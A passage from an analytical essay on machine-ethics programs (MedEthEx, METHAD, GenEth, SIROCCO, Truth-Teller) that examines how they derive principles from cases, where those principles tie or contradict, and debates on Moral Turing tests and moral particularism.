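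Different autonomy scores would also solve the problem, even without a threshold. On the team's scale, the gap between accepting and trying again is 3 points for a fully autonomous refusal and 2 for any other. A fully autonomous refusal therefore counts only one and a half times as much, and changing the weight can't alter that ratio because it multiplies both gaps. But if accepting scored 5.5 for a fully autonomous refusal and 0.5 for any other, weights of 1, ½ and 1 would give all the right verdicts. The simple version therefore fails as much because of the autonomy scores the team chose as because of the nature of the duties.

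Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier paper of theirs for the claim about weights, and they may have had only the simple version in mind. They also preferred clauses because they didn't know in advance what formal properties the relations between the duties would have, such as whether they were transitive, and because clauses let them check automatically that a principle was consistent.

### One grade worse

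The three evaluators no longer give the same verdicts outside the 18 cases. Suppose a hospital decides that death deserves its own grade, above other severe harms. The religious patient who refuses the antibiotic now has *n* = 3, *b* = 2 and *f* = 1.

The table has no row for him. The rule still gives the verdict "accept", because his refusal is fully autonomous. The weighted score is 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the weighted evaluator's verdict is "try again". It used to give the right verdict on him, and nothing about him has changed. Its builders could fix this by raising the autonomy weight above 6. But any weight above 4 gives the right verdicts on the original 18 cases, so those cases gave the builders no reason to choose 7 over 5.

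It is less clear what MedEthEx itself would do. The clause built around the religious patient allows any difference in nonmaleficence, but the program represents "any" as "at least −4", because −4 was the lowest difference possible. With the new grade the difference is −6. If we take the clause literally, it no longer applies, and neither do the others, so the program has no verdict. We can't tell from the training which reading is right. The religious patient's difference was −4, so his case doesn't show whether a fully autonomous refusal is final however bad the harm, or only when the harm is no worse than his. The English version of the rule has no such limit, but the team wrote that version, so it doesn't settle the question.

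As far as support is concerned, this is only a difference in how the evaluators generalize. The normative reasons for leaving the man alone are the same whichever evaluator the hospital buys. Similarly, two formulas can fit the same measurements and predict different results for the next one without justifying the old measurements differently.

But the evaluators also treat the man's refusal differently in the original case, where they agree on the verdict. The weighted evaluator scores his death and lost benefit at 6, subtracts 5 for his autonomy, and accepts his refusal because the result is one point below the threshold. The rule doesn't add anything up once the refusal is fully autonomous. The team's reason for accepting the refusal is that the decision concerns the patient's body, and he should control what happens to it. Nothing in that reason suggests that he should lose that control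 if the harm were slightly worse. The rule fits this reason and the score doesn't, so the evaluators seem to differ in what they base their verdicts on as well as in how they generalize. The new case makes this difference visible.

The rule's advantage is limited, though. MedEthEx doesn't represent the patient's body or anyone's right to control it. Its clause fits the reason because the program leaves out any duty it doesn't need to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The rule's verdict also isn't obviously right for a man who is about to die. A patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right never to hear about it again. Trying again means another conversation, and some doctors would think he can put up with one more.

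Rules can also generalize badly. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs for a willing patient, so autonomy is equal on both sides. One drug is one point better at avoiding harm, and the other brings three points more benefit. The clause built around the man who denies his cancer favors the safer drug, and the clause built around the man with the facial growth favors the more beneficial one, so MedEthEx would rank each drug above the other. This clash can't arise when a patient refuses treatment, because avoiding harm and bringing benefit then never favor different actions. But the team planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same three duties, and they listed consistency first among the things a good ethical theory needs. A program that picks the higher total can't contradict itself like this, because two totals can't each be larger than the other.

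### A weighted successor

METHAD, a later program that handles many kinds of dilemma, ran into a similar problem with religious patients. Its developers, Meier, Hein and colleagues, wrote in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) that they knew of only one earlier attempt to build an adviser for clinical ethics, MedEthEx, and that it had never got past an early prototype. They considered having METHAD learn rules, as MedEthEx had, but decided that real cases combine so many factors that the list of rules would be very long and convoluted. They also wanted verdicts that could fall between true and false.

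METHAD is a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity to consent or the principle of autonomy. A user enters 20 facts about the case, the nodes pass numbers along the connections until the numbers settle, and the program returns a figure between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favor). Its builders set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random guesses and repeatedly combines the best ones. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a training set of 69 published cases from clinical ethics committees.

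In most of those cases, the patient wanted the treatment that was medically best. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, recalls that very few patients had refused a highly beneficial treatment, and that those who did usually refused on religious grounds. METHAD therefore failed to learn that a competent patient's refusal overrides the benefits, even if the patient will die as a result. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. Overall, the program agreed with human ethicists on 75% of cases it hadn't seen, which Meier calls good for a pilot study but far too low for clinical use.

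The missing principle was a competent patient's right to refuse treatment, which the law protects, as Meier and colleagues point out. Any of the ethicists on the team could have stated it in a sentence, but a program that learns only from verdicts has to infer it from the pattern of cases. People can, however, inspect METHAD's weights and compare them with their own views, which a bare table of verdicts would not allow.

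### Who judged the patient's autonomy?

In the 18 cases, the verdict depends most on *f*, which represents whether the man is making his own choice. Changing *f* changes the verdict for seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. The table, the rule and the score all take *f* as an input, so someone else has already decided its value before any of them is applied.

Anderson and colleagues call a patient's decision fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient must sufficiently understand his situation and what will happen without treatment. He must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. He must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears or values that will probably change over time. Medical facts help in judging all three, but they don't determine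 how much understanding or freedom is sufficient. That depends partly on when it is acceptable to leave a person to the consequences of his choice, which is close to the question the program is supposed to answer.

The religious patient passes, apparently because he has held his beliefs for a long time, and the man who has heard rumors fails because he has been misinformed. Most people would probably agree with both judgments. But a patient might have grown up in a strict sect that forbids medication, with a family who will never speak to him again if he takes the antibiotic. His beliefs are long-standing, but he is also under pressure from other people. All three evaluators would give the verdict to accept his refusal if *f* is 1 and to try again if *f* is 0.

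*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes MedEthEx as a system that derives its decision rules from the intuitions of biomedical ethicists. This is true of the four clauses, but the ethicists' views also shaped the questions that turn a patient's story into scores, and the program didn't learn those questions from cases. The scores also depend on the health worker who answers the questions. By the team's definition, the autonomy score records what she believes about the refusal, and she is also the person who recommended the treatment. If she assumes that anyone who refuses her advice isn't thinking clearly, she can easily get a verdict of "try again".

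METHAD instead computes a value for autonomy from facts such as the patient's decision-making capacity and whether they are of age. Staff can enter these facts together with the patient, which Meier and colleagues especially recommend for subjective matters. They note that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities, so a doctor who fills in the form alone could enter answers that bias the recommendation.

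Leaving these judgments to people is reasonable. A court also divides the work, with a jury deciding what happened and a judge applying the law, and MedEthEx at least makes a hurried doctor ask whether her patient understands what he is refusing. But the division limits what the program can justify. It can give the patient's daughter this justification: the refusal was fully autonomous, so the rule requires the doctor to accept it. If she replies that her father is only afraid of losing his family, she is disputing the score, and adding a clause to the rule would not help. Either the ethicists would have to reconsider their questions or the doctor would have to reconsider her answers.

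## GenEth: principles traced to cases and tested by agreement with ethicists

MedEthEx could learn how to balance three duties, but its builders had to choose the duties and their scales beforehand. The Andersons' later program GenEth starts with no duties and builds a list by questioning an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue for trusting the principles it learns because a user can trace each clause of a principle to the cases behind it, and because ethicists mostly agreed with the resulting verdicts.

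### Six driving cases

GenEth describes an action by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gets a whole number, positive if it is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature also has a corresponding duty to minimize it (as with harm) or maximize it. As in MedEthEx, each action has a score on each duty, and a case is the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

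The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. It has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of his lane on an empty road. In that order, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The right verdict is to take control, so the case is the first set of scores minus the second, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The table gives all six cases, with the differences in the last five columns.

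| Case | Situation | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | hay bale ahead, driver brakes, vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
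| 5 | driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | person ahead, driver hasn't begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A GenEth principle has the same form as one from MedEthEx, a list of alternative clauses that set lower bounds on these differences. Action *a* is preferable to action *b* if, for some clause *j*, *dᵢ*(*a*) − *dᵢ*(*b*) ≥ *vᵢⱼ* for every duty *i*, where *dᵢ* is an action's score on duty *i* and *vᵢⱼ* is the bound that clause *j* sets for that duty.

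GenEth begins with the lowest possible bounds, so every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises them until the principle rejects all the cases with their verdicts reversed. If this also shuts out a correct case, the program adds another clause to let it back in. After Case 1, the principle had one clause, which required only that the better action be no more than one point worse on autonomy. Case 2 failed that test, so the program added a clause about staying in lane. After all six cases, it had five clauses:

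1. Lane is at least 1.
2. Collision is at least 1.
3. Harm is at least 1.
4. Speed is at least 1 and harm is at least −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed and harm are all at least −1.

The Andersons paraphrase this to mean that staying in one's lane is important, that a car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

### Rules instead of a table

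Anderson and Anderson say that listing the right verdict for every instance would be difficult or impossible when there are many possible actions. A rule can be much shorter than such a list because the verdict depends on only a few features.

In the driving example, this reason is weaker than it sounds. By the sixth case, the differences for collision, speed and harm could run from −4 to 4, and those for lane and autonomy from −2 to 2, giving 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible differences between two actions. Half of them are mirror images of the other half, so only half need judging. A car manufacturer could afford to have a committee fill in the whole table, which would take about nineteen eight-hour days at one judgment a minute.

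The Andersons' other reason is that a machine can cite explicit principles to justify what it does, which is their general argument for such principles. They also rejected support vector machines, a statistical classification method, because its models explain almost nothing. Agreed verdicts in ethics are also scarce, and the Andersons think their own method works better with few examples.

### A tie between a lane and a life

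An explicit principle is also easy to check against new cases. In this invented one, a cyclist has fallen in the road and the driver starts to swerve around her. Action A is to take control and hold the lane, which gravely endangers the cyclist. Action B is to let the driver leave the lane, which protects her. A scores (0, 1, −1, 0, −2) and B scores (0, −1, 1, 0, 2). (Collision is 0 for both, as it is when there is a person ahead in Case 6.)

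A minus B is (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). The lane difference is at least 1, so A is preferable by clause 1. B minus A is (0, −2, 2, 0, 4). The harm difference is at least 1, so B is preferable by clause 3.

When a principle returns "preferable" in both directions, GenEth counts the two actions as equal. Its starting principle makes all actions equal in this way. The learned principle therefore treats holding the lane and protecting the cyclist as equal. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview, Michael Anderson suggests that a machine whose duties are nearly tied could choose either action when time runs out. That would be fine if the considerations really were close, but here it would leave the cyclist's safety to chance.

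Such ties are common. The six cases leave 12,995 of the 18,225 possible differences (71%) unsettled, meaning they come out as "preferable" both ways. The count gives equal weight to combinations that would rarely occur on a road, so it doesn't predict how often a car would face a tie.

Suppose a third action, C, is to take control, hold the lane and brake, which neither endangers the cyclist nor fully protects her. It scores (0, 1, −1, 0, 0). C is better than A, since the two differ only on harm. But C ties with B, because clause 1 favors C and clause 3 favors B. So A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C is better than A. The Andersons say that a principle can define a transitive ranking, which a machine could use to sort its possible actions and find the best, but this principle can't consistently sort these three.

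They warn that so few cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system might face, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. This is a fair but partial reply. If an ethicist entered the cyclist's case with the verdict that B is right, GenEth would have to stop clause 1 from favoring A. It could only do this by raising the bound for harm, because on every other duty A minus B is the same as in Case 2, which the clause still has to cover. The smallest increase that would work is to add the condition that the harm difference is at least −3. But if the cyclist were in somewhat less danger, with a harm difference of −2, the other action would still tie with staying in lane, and the ethicist would have to enter another case.

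Even on this reply, somebody has to notice the mistake, and the principle doesn't help with that. The ethicist can see that the tie is absurd because she knows that drivers stay in their lanes largely so that nobody gets hurt. GenEth scores lane-keeping separately, and nothing in the program connects that score to anyone's safety. Until the ethicist corrects the principle, it can produce a verdict for A that no good reason supports, even though it fits every training case.

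The Andersons call verdicts on untested cases "provisional". Their earlier paper, *GENETH*, illustrates this with a single duty that one action satisfies and the other violates, giving a difference of 2. The program first learns that a difference of at least −1 is enough to prefer an action. This rule correctly covers a difference of 1, but it also covers 0, where neither action is better. The bound has to rise to 1 to correct this.

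### Precedents as justification

GenEth displays a graph that links each case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. These links are easy to check by hand, and doing so reveals a slip in the 2014 paper. Anderson and Anderson write that Case 1 falls under the fourth clause and Case 5 under the fifth, but in the order they print the clauses, Case 1 falls under the fifth and Case 5 under the fourth.

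When a machine acts on a clause, its users can look up the cases behind that clause. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, say that those cases justify the action by analogy. A person affected by the verdict can read about the earlier driver and decide whether his situation was like hers, instead of being told only that clause 1 applied.

This kind of justification looks circular, though, because GenEth accepts only principles that reproduce the verdicts on its training cases. If the car takes control from a drifting driver and Case 2 is given as the reason, that reason is the ethicists' verdict on the same situation. The principle's clause adds no support for the verdict, because the program shaped the clause to fit it.

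The justification is no longer circular when the situation is new, because a precedent can then give the verdict some support, provided the old case resembles the new one in the ways that matter. In the cyclist's case, the verdict for A traces back to Case 2, where the road was empty. The verdict for B traces back to Cases 3, 4 and 6, and in Case 6 there is also a person in front of the car. Anyone reading these precedents would follow Case 6 and set Case 2 aside. The program shows the cases, so a reader can make that choice, but the program cannot make it.

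### Rawls's method

In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says that the principle MedEthEx learned "gives credence" to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method, because the team had abstracted a plausible principle from intuitions about cases and tested it on further cases. If GenEth follows Rawls's method, moving from cases to a principle and back isn't viciously circular, since principles and judgments are supposed to support each other.

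Rawls first set out a version of the method in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), before he named it. He begins with the judges, who need ordinary intelligence and knowledge of the world, and a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests. They must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides and being alert to their own prejudices. Rawls doesn't require them to accept any particular ethical principle, because their agreement with it would then prove nothing.

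A competent judge's opinion counts only under certain conditions. She must have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. The conflict of interests must be real, and she must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing. She must feel certain, and other competent judges must tend to agree with her about similar cases. She also must not have reached her verdict by consciously applying a principle, because the judgments are supposed to test principles and can't test the ones used to reach them.

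Anyone who applies the principles intelligently and consistently must reach the verdicts that the judges reached without them. This match alone does not justify the principles. Rawls also wants competent judges to accept them after open discussion, and wants them to settle cases that had left the judges perplexed or divided. He also expects that people who notice a conflict between a sound principle and a judgment will sometimes give up the judgment.

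GenEth follows part of this procedure. The earlier GenEth paper describes a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. The ethicist judged that it should not notify the overseer if the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Because the right action in this case lacked a benefit, GenEth inferred a duty to *minimize* benefit and prompted the ethicist to confirm it. She declined and added respect for autonomy as the missing consideration.

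She then entered a case where the medicine would rid the patient of debilitating symptoms, and judged that the system should notify. This case had the same scores as the first but the opposite verdict. GenEth detected the contradiction, and she resolved it by widening the scale for benefit. Another contradiction arose over a patient who wouldn't respond at all, and she resolved it by adding a new feature, interaction. She could also have changed one of her verdicts.

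A person who judges two cases differently has to find a difference between them or change her mind, and one strength of GenEth is that it enforces this requirement. As with MedEthEx, though, a challenge has to take the form of another case, and in GenEth the ethicist supplies the answer.

The Andersons also departed from Rawls by using imagined cases, which he excluded, and by seeking a consensus of ethicists. Rawls's judges need no training in ethics, but Susan Anderson says that applied ethicists have an expertise others lack. Another difference is that the ethicist scores the features at the same time as she gives the verdict. If she already believes that autonomy should yield to serious harm, she may choose scores that fit, and the principle the program then seems to discover will be the one she already held.

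The largest difference is that when a GenEth principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, the program always revises the principle. An ethicist may find the resulting principle convincing and go back to change a verdict, but then she, not the program, has done the second half of Rawls's method. The principle can therefore be no better supported than the verdicts it was derived from, unless people who didn't supply those verdicts also examine it.

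### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases used to train the program. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

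One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Excluding that ethicist's answers, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Two of the others disagreed with the program three times each, one four times and one seven times. A majority of the five agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed on 17. The most contested dilemma was the one about refused treatment, which MedEthEx had also dealt with.

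GenEth has to reproduce its training verdicts, so when outside ethicists agree with its answers to the training questions, this shows that they share the judgments somebody gave the program. Their agreement partly addresses the worry about relying on one project's ethicist, but only the remaining 40% or so of the questions test how the principles handle new cases.

The test had two new questions about driving, one about a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit and one about a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay. Neither involves a conflict between the duty to stay in lane and a person's safety, so the test could not have revealed the tie over the cyclist.

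The test also compares only answers, so it can't distinguish evaluators that always give the same verdicts but reach them differently. An ethicist could agree with the program for a reason that appears nowhere in its clauses. Even so, agreement among informed people is some evidence that a verdict has support.

The Andersons think the score would rise if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. It probably would, but a question that points the ethicist to the features the program represents also gives her much of the program's analysis, so her agreement would count for less.

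### Moral Turing tests

The test was inspired by the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) describes two moral versions. One restricts the conversation to morality. In the other, the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a person and one by a machine, and has to pick out the machine.

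Allen and his coauthors saw that an interrogator might identify a machine because it behaved better than a person. They therefore also considered a comparative test, in which the interrogator says which of the two participants, one human and one machine, is less moral. The machine passes if the interrogator doesn't choose it more often than the human.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that even these variations are wrongly based on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the interrogator or despite inadequate reasoning, and a capable machine might do less good than it could because it was copying people. They would rather engineers design transparent, accountable reasoning whose results can be verified before people depend on the system.

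The charge about reasoning applies to GenEth, because matching answers can hide a defective principle, but the charge of deception doesn't, since nobody had to mistake it for a person. GenEth does better by Arnold and Scheutz's standard than by its own test. Anyone can read the five driving clauses and discover the tie before the car is on the road, whereas the 28 test questions might never reveal it. Verification can show that a car will follow its principle in every possible situation, but somebody still has to judge whether the principle is any good.

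Thomas and Hussain object that both versions they describe measure whether a machine can apply moral words to actions, not whether it acts morally. A person may be good at saying that helping others is right and never help anyone. The objection matters a great deal for a car, because the ethicists read that a person was in front of the vehicle, while a real car would have to detect the person and score the danger before any clause applied. It matters less for an adviser that only judges cases people describe to it.

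Another objection is that AI systems don't capture the meaning of the data they process, a view that *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* attributes to Stahl. The paper contrasts this with the approach of Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who explore what the test can do if we treat machines only *as if* they were moral. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn defends passing the test as good enough evidence that a machine acts morally. But Block's conversation machine could pass any such test of limited length, so anyone who shares Block's view of that machine will need to know how a machine produced its answers.

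Language models can argue about morality in ordinary prose. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated the model's moral reasoning above the humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked to identify the source of each evaluation, they did better than chance.

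GPT-4 therefore failed the imitation test but did very well on quality. Participants may have recognized its answers because they were better, which is the problem the comparative version was meant to avoid. However, the ratings are weak evidence about justification. GenEth's judges were ethicists who chose a verdict for themselves, while these participants assessed finished prose, and people can find a moral argument intelligent and trustworthy even when its conclusion is wrong. We also can't tell from their ratings whether the model reached its verdicts for the reasons it wrote down.

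## SIROCCO: a program that supplies cases and principles but no verdict

GenEth gives a verdict and shows people the cases behind it, so they can judge how well those cases fit. SIROCCO, a program for engineering ethics by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, leaves the verdict to the user. The user describes a problem, and SIROCCO returns past cases and sections of a professional code that may be relevant. The user can draw reasons from this material, which a bare moral table doesn't provide.

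McLaren built SIROCCO's collection of cases from the opinions of the Board of Ethical Review, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States created in 1954. The board has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code applies to specific circumstances.

*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) introduces a "limited but expressive" language for entering cases. People translate each case into short standard statements about who did what, and in what order. The program first searches for past cases that contain many of the same kinds of statement. It then compares the best matches with the new case in more detail, checking whether the people and events correspond.

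In one of McLaren's examples, tenants sue the owner of their apartment building over its defects, and the owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect it. The engineer finds structural faults that the lawsuit doesn't mention and that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep them confidential, and he does. SIROCCO lists the sections of the code that put public safety first and those that require engineers to serve clients faithfully and keep clients' secrets. It also lists earlier cases and points to one in which safety overrode loyalty to the client.

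This hint is almost a verdict, and it matches the board's finding that the engineer had acted unethically. But SIROCCO's user still has to decide whether the old case is similar enough to the new one. SIROCCO also supplies a section on confidentiality, which a user who would prefer to keep quiet could cite.

McLaren and Ashley (2000) report that SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately than rival methods. The rival methods did not use information about how the experts had applied each principle to the facts, so the result suggests that this information is worth storing. It does not show whether engineers who use the program reach better verdicts.

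### Truth-Teller compares two cases

McLaren and his colleague Kevin Ashley had already built a program that examines how alike two cases are. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) illustrates the program with two people who have something awkward to disclose. Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old.

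People enter each case as a network of persons, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action. Truth-Teller then works in four phases:

1. It pairs reasons that match. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry owes the other teams a game played by the rules. The program classes both reasons as fairness.
2. It grades the reasons. Victor's is stronger here, because clients place more trust in their lawyer than opposing teams place in a coach.
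3. It selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning.
4. It turns them into prose.

The resulting text contains arguments on both sides. Victor has the stronger duty of fairness, but Terry would also set children an example of honesty, and the advantage he would give up is probably small. Terry's reasons for telling the truth are all unselfish, while Victor may hope that honesty will bring him business later. The program doesn't produce a verdict on whether either man should speak up.

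But when the program compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of his ex-wife, it reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare because only Josh's decision puts a life at risk. It doesn't argue about who has more reason to tell the truth.

Truth-Teller grades reasons by comparing them rather than by adding up scores. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of four other qualities (trust, duty, altruism and being backed by a principle) and behind on none. Read literally, this definition allows two reasons each to be stronger than the other. A selfish reason with a life at stake is stronger than an unselfish one with little at stake, because its consequences are more critical. But the unselfish reason is also stronger than the selfish one, because it is ahead on altruism, as long as it isn't behind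 on the other three qualities. MedEthEx had the same problem with its two drugs. The contradiction matters less in Truth-Teller, because the program presents arguments for both sides and doesn't choose between them.

Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as if marking short answers by undergraduates. They knew that people had written some of the texts but not which ones. McLaren and Ashley report these average grades:

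| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, on random pairs of cases | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all comparing Victor with someone else | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. The comparison is rough, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge, because there were only two human texts and both were about different pairs of cases from the program's. But it tests justification more directly than counting how often ethicists agree with a program's verdicts, because these ethicists were grading reasons. Several of them complained that the program's texts contained no "what if" questions, such as what would follow if an assumption about the case were false.

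The people who enter a case into Truth-Teller also supply its reasons, such as a client's right to know. The program's comparisons depend on those reasons, whereas a table's verdicts don't depend on the justifications stored beside them. If Victor were dealing with someone who had no special reason to trust him, the program would have to drop its argument about trust.

### Principles defined by their cases

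McLaren (2003) explains in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* why he relies so heavily on cases. We can define a term intensionally, by stating a condition that things must meet, or extensionally, by pointing to the things it covers. McLaren thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define moral principles intensionally so that verdicts follow by deduction, because the principles' terms are too open. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and these links gradually build up an extensional definition of the principle.

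On this view, a rule stated without its cases lacks part of its meaning. Two engineers can both sign a code that puts public safety first and still disagree about whether a small crack in a wall justifies breaking a confidence. They would learn more from the board's past decisions than from rereading the rule. A programmer who encodes the rule without consulting those decisions has to choose how serious a danger must be to justify breaking a confidence, and the program will then apply the programmer's threshold as if it came from the code.

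Cases don't settle everything either. MedEthEx was trained on four patient cases, which left unclear whether a fully autonomous refusal of treatment is final however bad the harm. Any finite list of cases leaves such questions open, because the next case will differ from all of them in some way, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Can morality be put into rules?

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about rules in general. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. When his teacher objects, he sincerely replies that he is going on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers won't help, because they fit his understanding of the instruction as well as the teacher's. The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting the first, but he could misunderstand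 that too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always mean interpreting it. At some point people continue as they have learned to, within a shared practice.

John McDowell applied this to ethics in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*. He thought that a kind person is sensitive to what each situation requires, and that no set of rules captures what she sees. However carefully she wrote down her idea of kindness, applying the rules mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind about kindness. McDowell expected the objection that she must be following some hidden formula if she acts consistently, and he answered that even continuing a number series doesn't work like that.

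These arguments raise different problems for rules. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil suggests that citing a rule never completes a justification, because people must already share an understanding of how to apply it. A computer can easily check whether a harm score is at least 1, but somebody has to recognize the patient's situation as a harm of that size. The example can't show that moral rules give wrong verdicts, because the pupil was doing arithmetic, and nobody concludes from his case that calculators add incorrectly.

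McDowell's argument predicts wrong verdicts, but only where new kinds of case keep arising. In a closed domain, anyone can turn a correct table into a correct set of rules by writing one rule for each row. The 18 cases of MedEthEx needed only a short rule. McDowell's prediction is more plausible for a hospital, where a new case may involve an interpreter who garbles warnings. Still, the failure of past codes doesn't prove that every code must fail.

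### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy went further and defended particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. His main argument is that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Jun Kyung You's student thesis, *Moral Artifacts*, discusses one of Dancy's examples, in which a driver hits a woman with his car and puts her in the hospital. We approve when he visits her and pays for special care, but not if he is doing it to seduce her away from her partner. *Moral Artifacts* adds that in this second case every further kindness makes his behavior look worse.

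Dancy was attacking the philosopher R. M. Hare's suggestion that a judgment carries over to any situation with all the properties that were our reasons for it. Both cases include the visits and the payments, yet the judgment doesn't carry over. Hare could reply that the absence of a plan to seduce her was one of our original reasons. But nobody approving of the ordinary driver had thought of such a plan, and endless other things could spoil the case, such as the driver trying to stop her from suing him.

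A generalist, who thinks moral judgment depends on principles, can try to add exceptions as they come up. You's example of the result is the principle that lying is bad except when playing the board game Diplomacy, and except when the principle doesn't apply. The last clause protects the principle from every counterexample, but a program couldn't use it because it gives no way to tell when the principle applies.

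The better reply is that a general rule can determine when a reason counts for an act and when it counts against it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in the 2000s that principles can specify when a feature counts as a reason. Suppose we score the driver's care *c* from 0 to 3 and let *m* be 1 if he is trying to seduce her and 0 if he isn't. The formula *c*(1 − 2*m*) then gives +3 for the most devoted care when he isn't trying to seduce her and −3 for the same care when he is. The formula is crude, but it is a general principle under which the same care can count for him or against him.

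Dancy's example is therefore a stronger objection to simple weighted evaluators than to rules. If a program gives care a fixed weight and adds it to the other scores, more care always raises the total or always lowers it. Its builders would need a score that depends on care and motive together, as this formula does.

Generalists also have an argument from learning. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pointed out in 2000 that we learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that right actions must therefore share a pattern, or we would have nothing to learn. This is persuasive, but the pattern might be too complicated for anyone, including a programmer, to write down. McDowell could also say that only someone who already shares the kind person's concerns can see the pattern.

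If the particularists are right, the religious patient's understanding and convictions would still be good reasons to leave him alone, even if no general principle connected those facts to the verdict. That would count against the Andersons' claim that a machine justifies its acts by citing an acceptable principle. If the principle has exceptions that nobody can list, citing it doesn't settle whether this patient is one of them, and someone has to look at the patient to find out. The principle could still be useful evidence, especially where exceptions are rare.

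### Guarini's network

A neural network can learn to classify cases without anyone giving it principles, so it looks like a way to test particularism. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe a network that Marcello Guarini trained in 2006 on cases of killing and letting die with different motives and consequences. It learned to classify the actions as acceptable or unacceptable, then gave plausible answers about cases it hadn't seen.

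Guarini concluded that a network can ease some of the worries about learning from cases without principles, but that moral reasoning involves more than such learning, because people also question what they have learned. He thought that a machine unable to revise its initial training would be safe only if its designers had made no moral or engineering mistakes, and that a machine able to revise it would probably need principles to do so.

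The network's success is weak evidence for particularism. Nobody gave it a principle, but once trained, it applies the same calculation to every case, and that calculation might match a principle someone could state. Guarini's point about revision is stronger. A particularist can reply that people often revise their views just by comparing cases, as GenEth's ethicist did. But to reconcile her verdicts, she had to say what made two patients different and treat that difference as relevant to other patients too. That is a small step toward a principle, though perhaps one with exceptions.

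### Should a program decide the clear cases?

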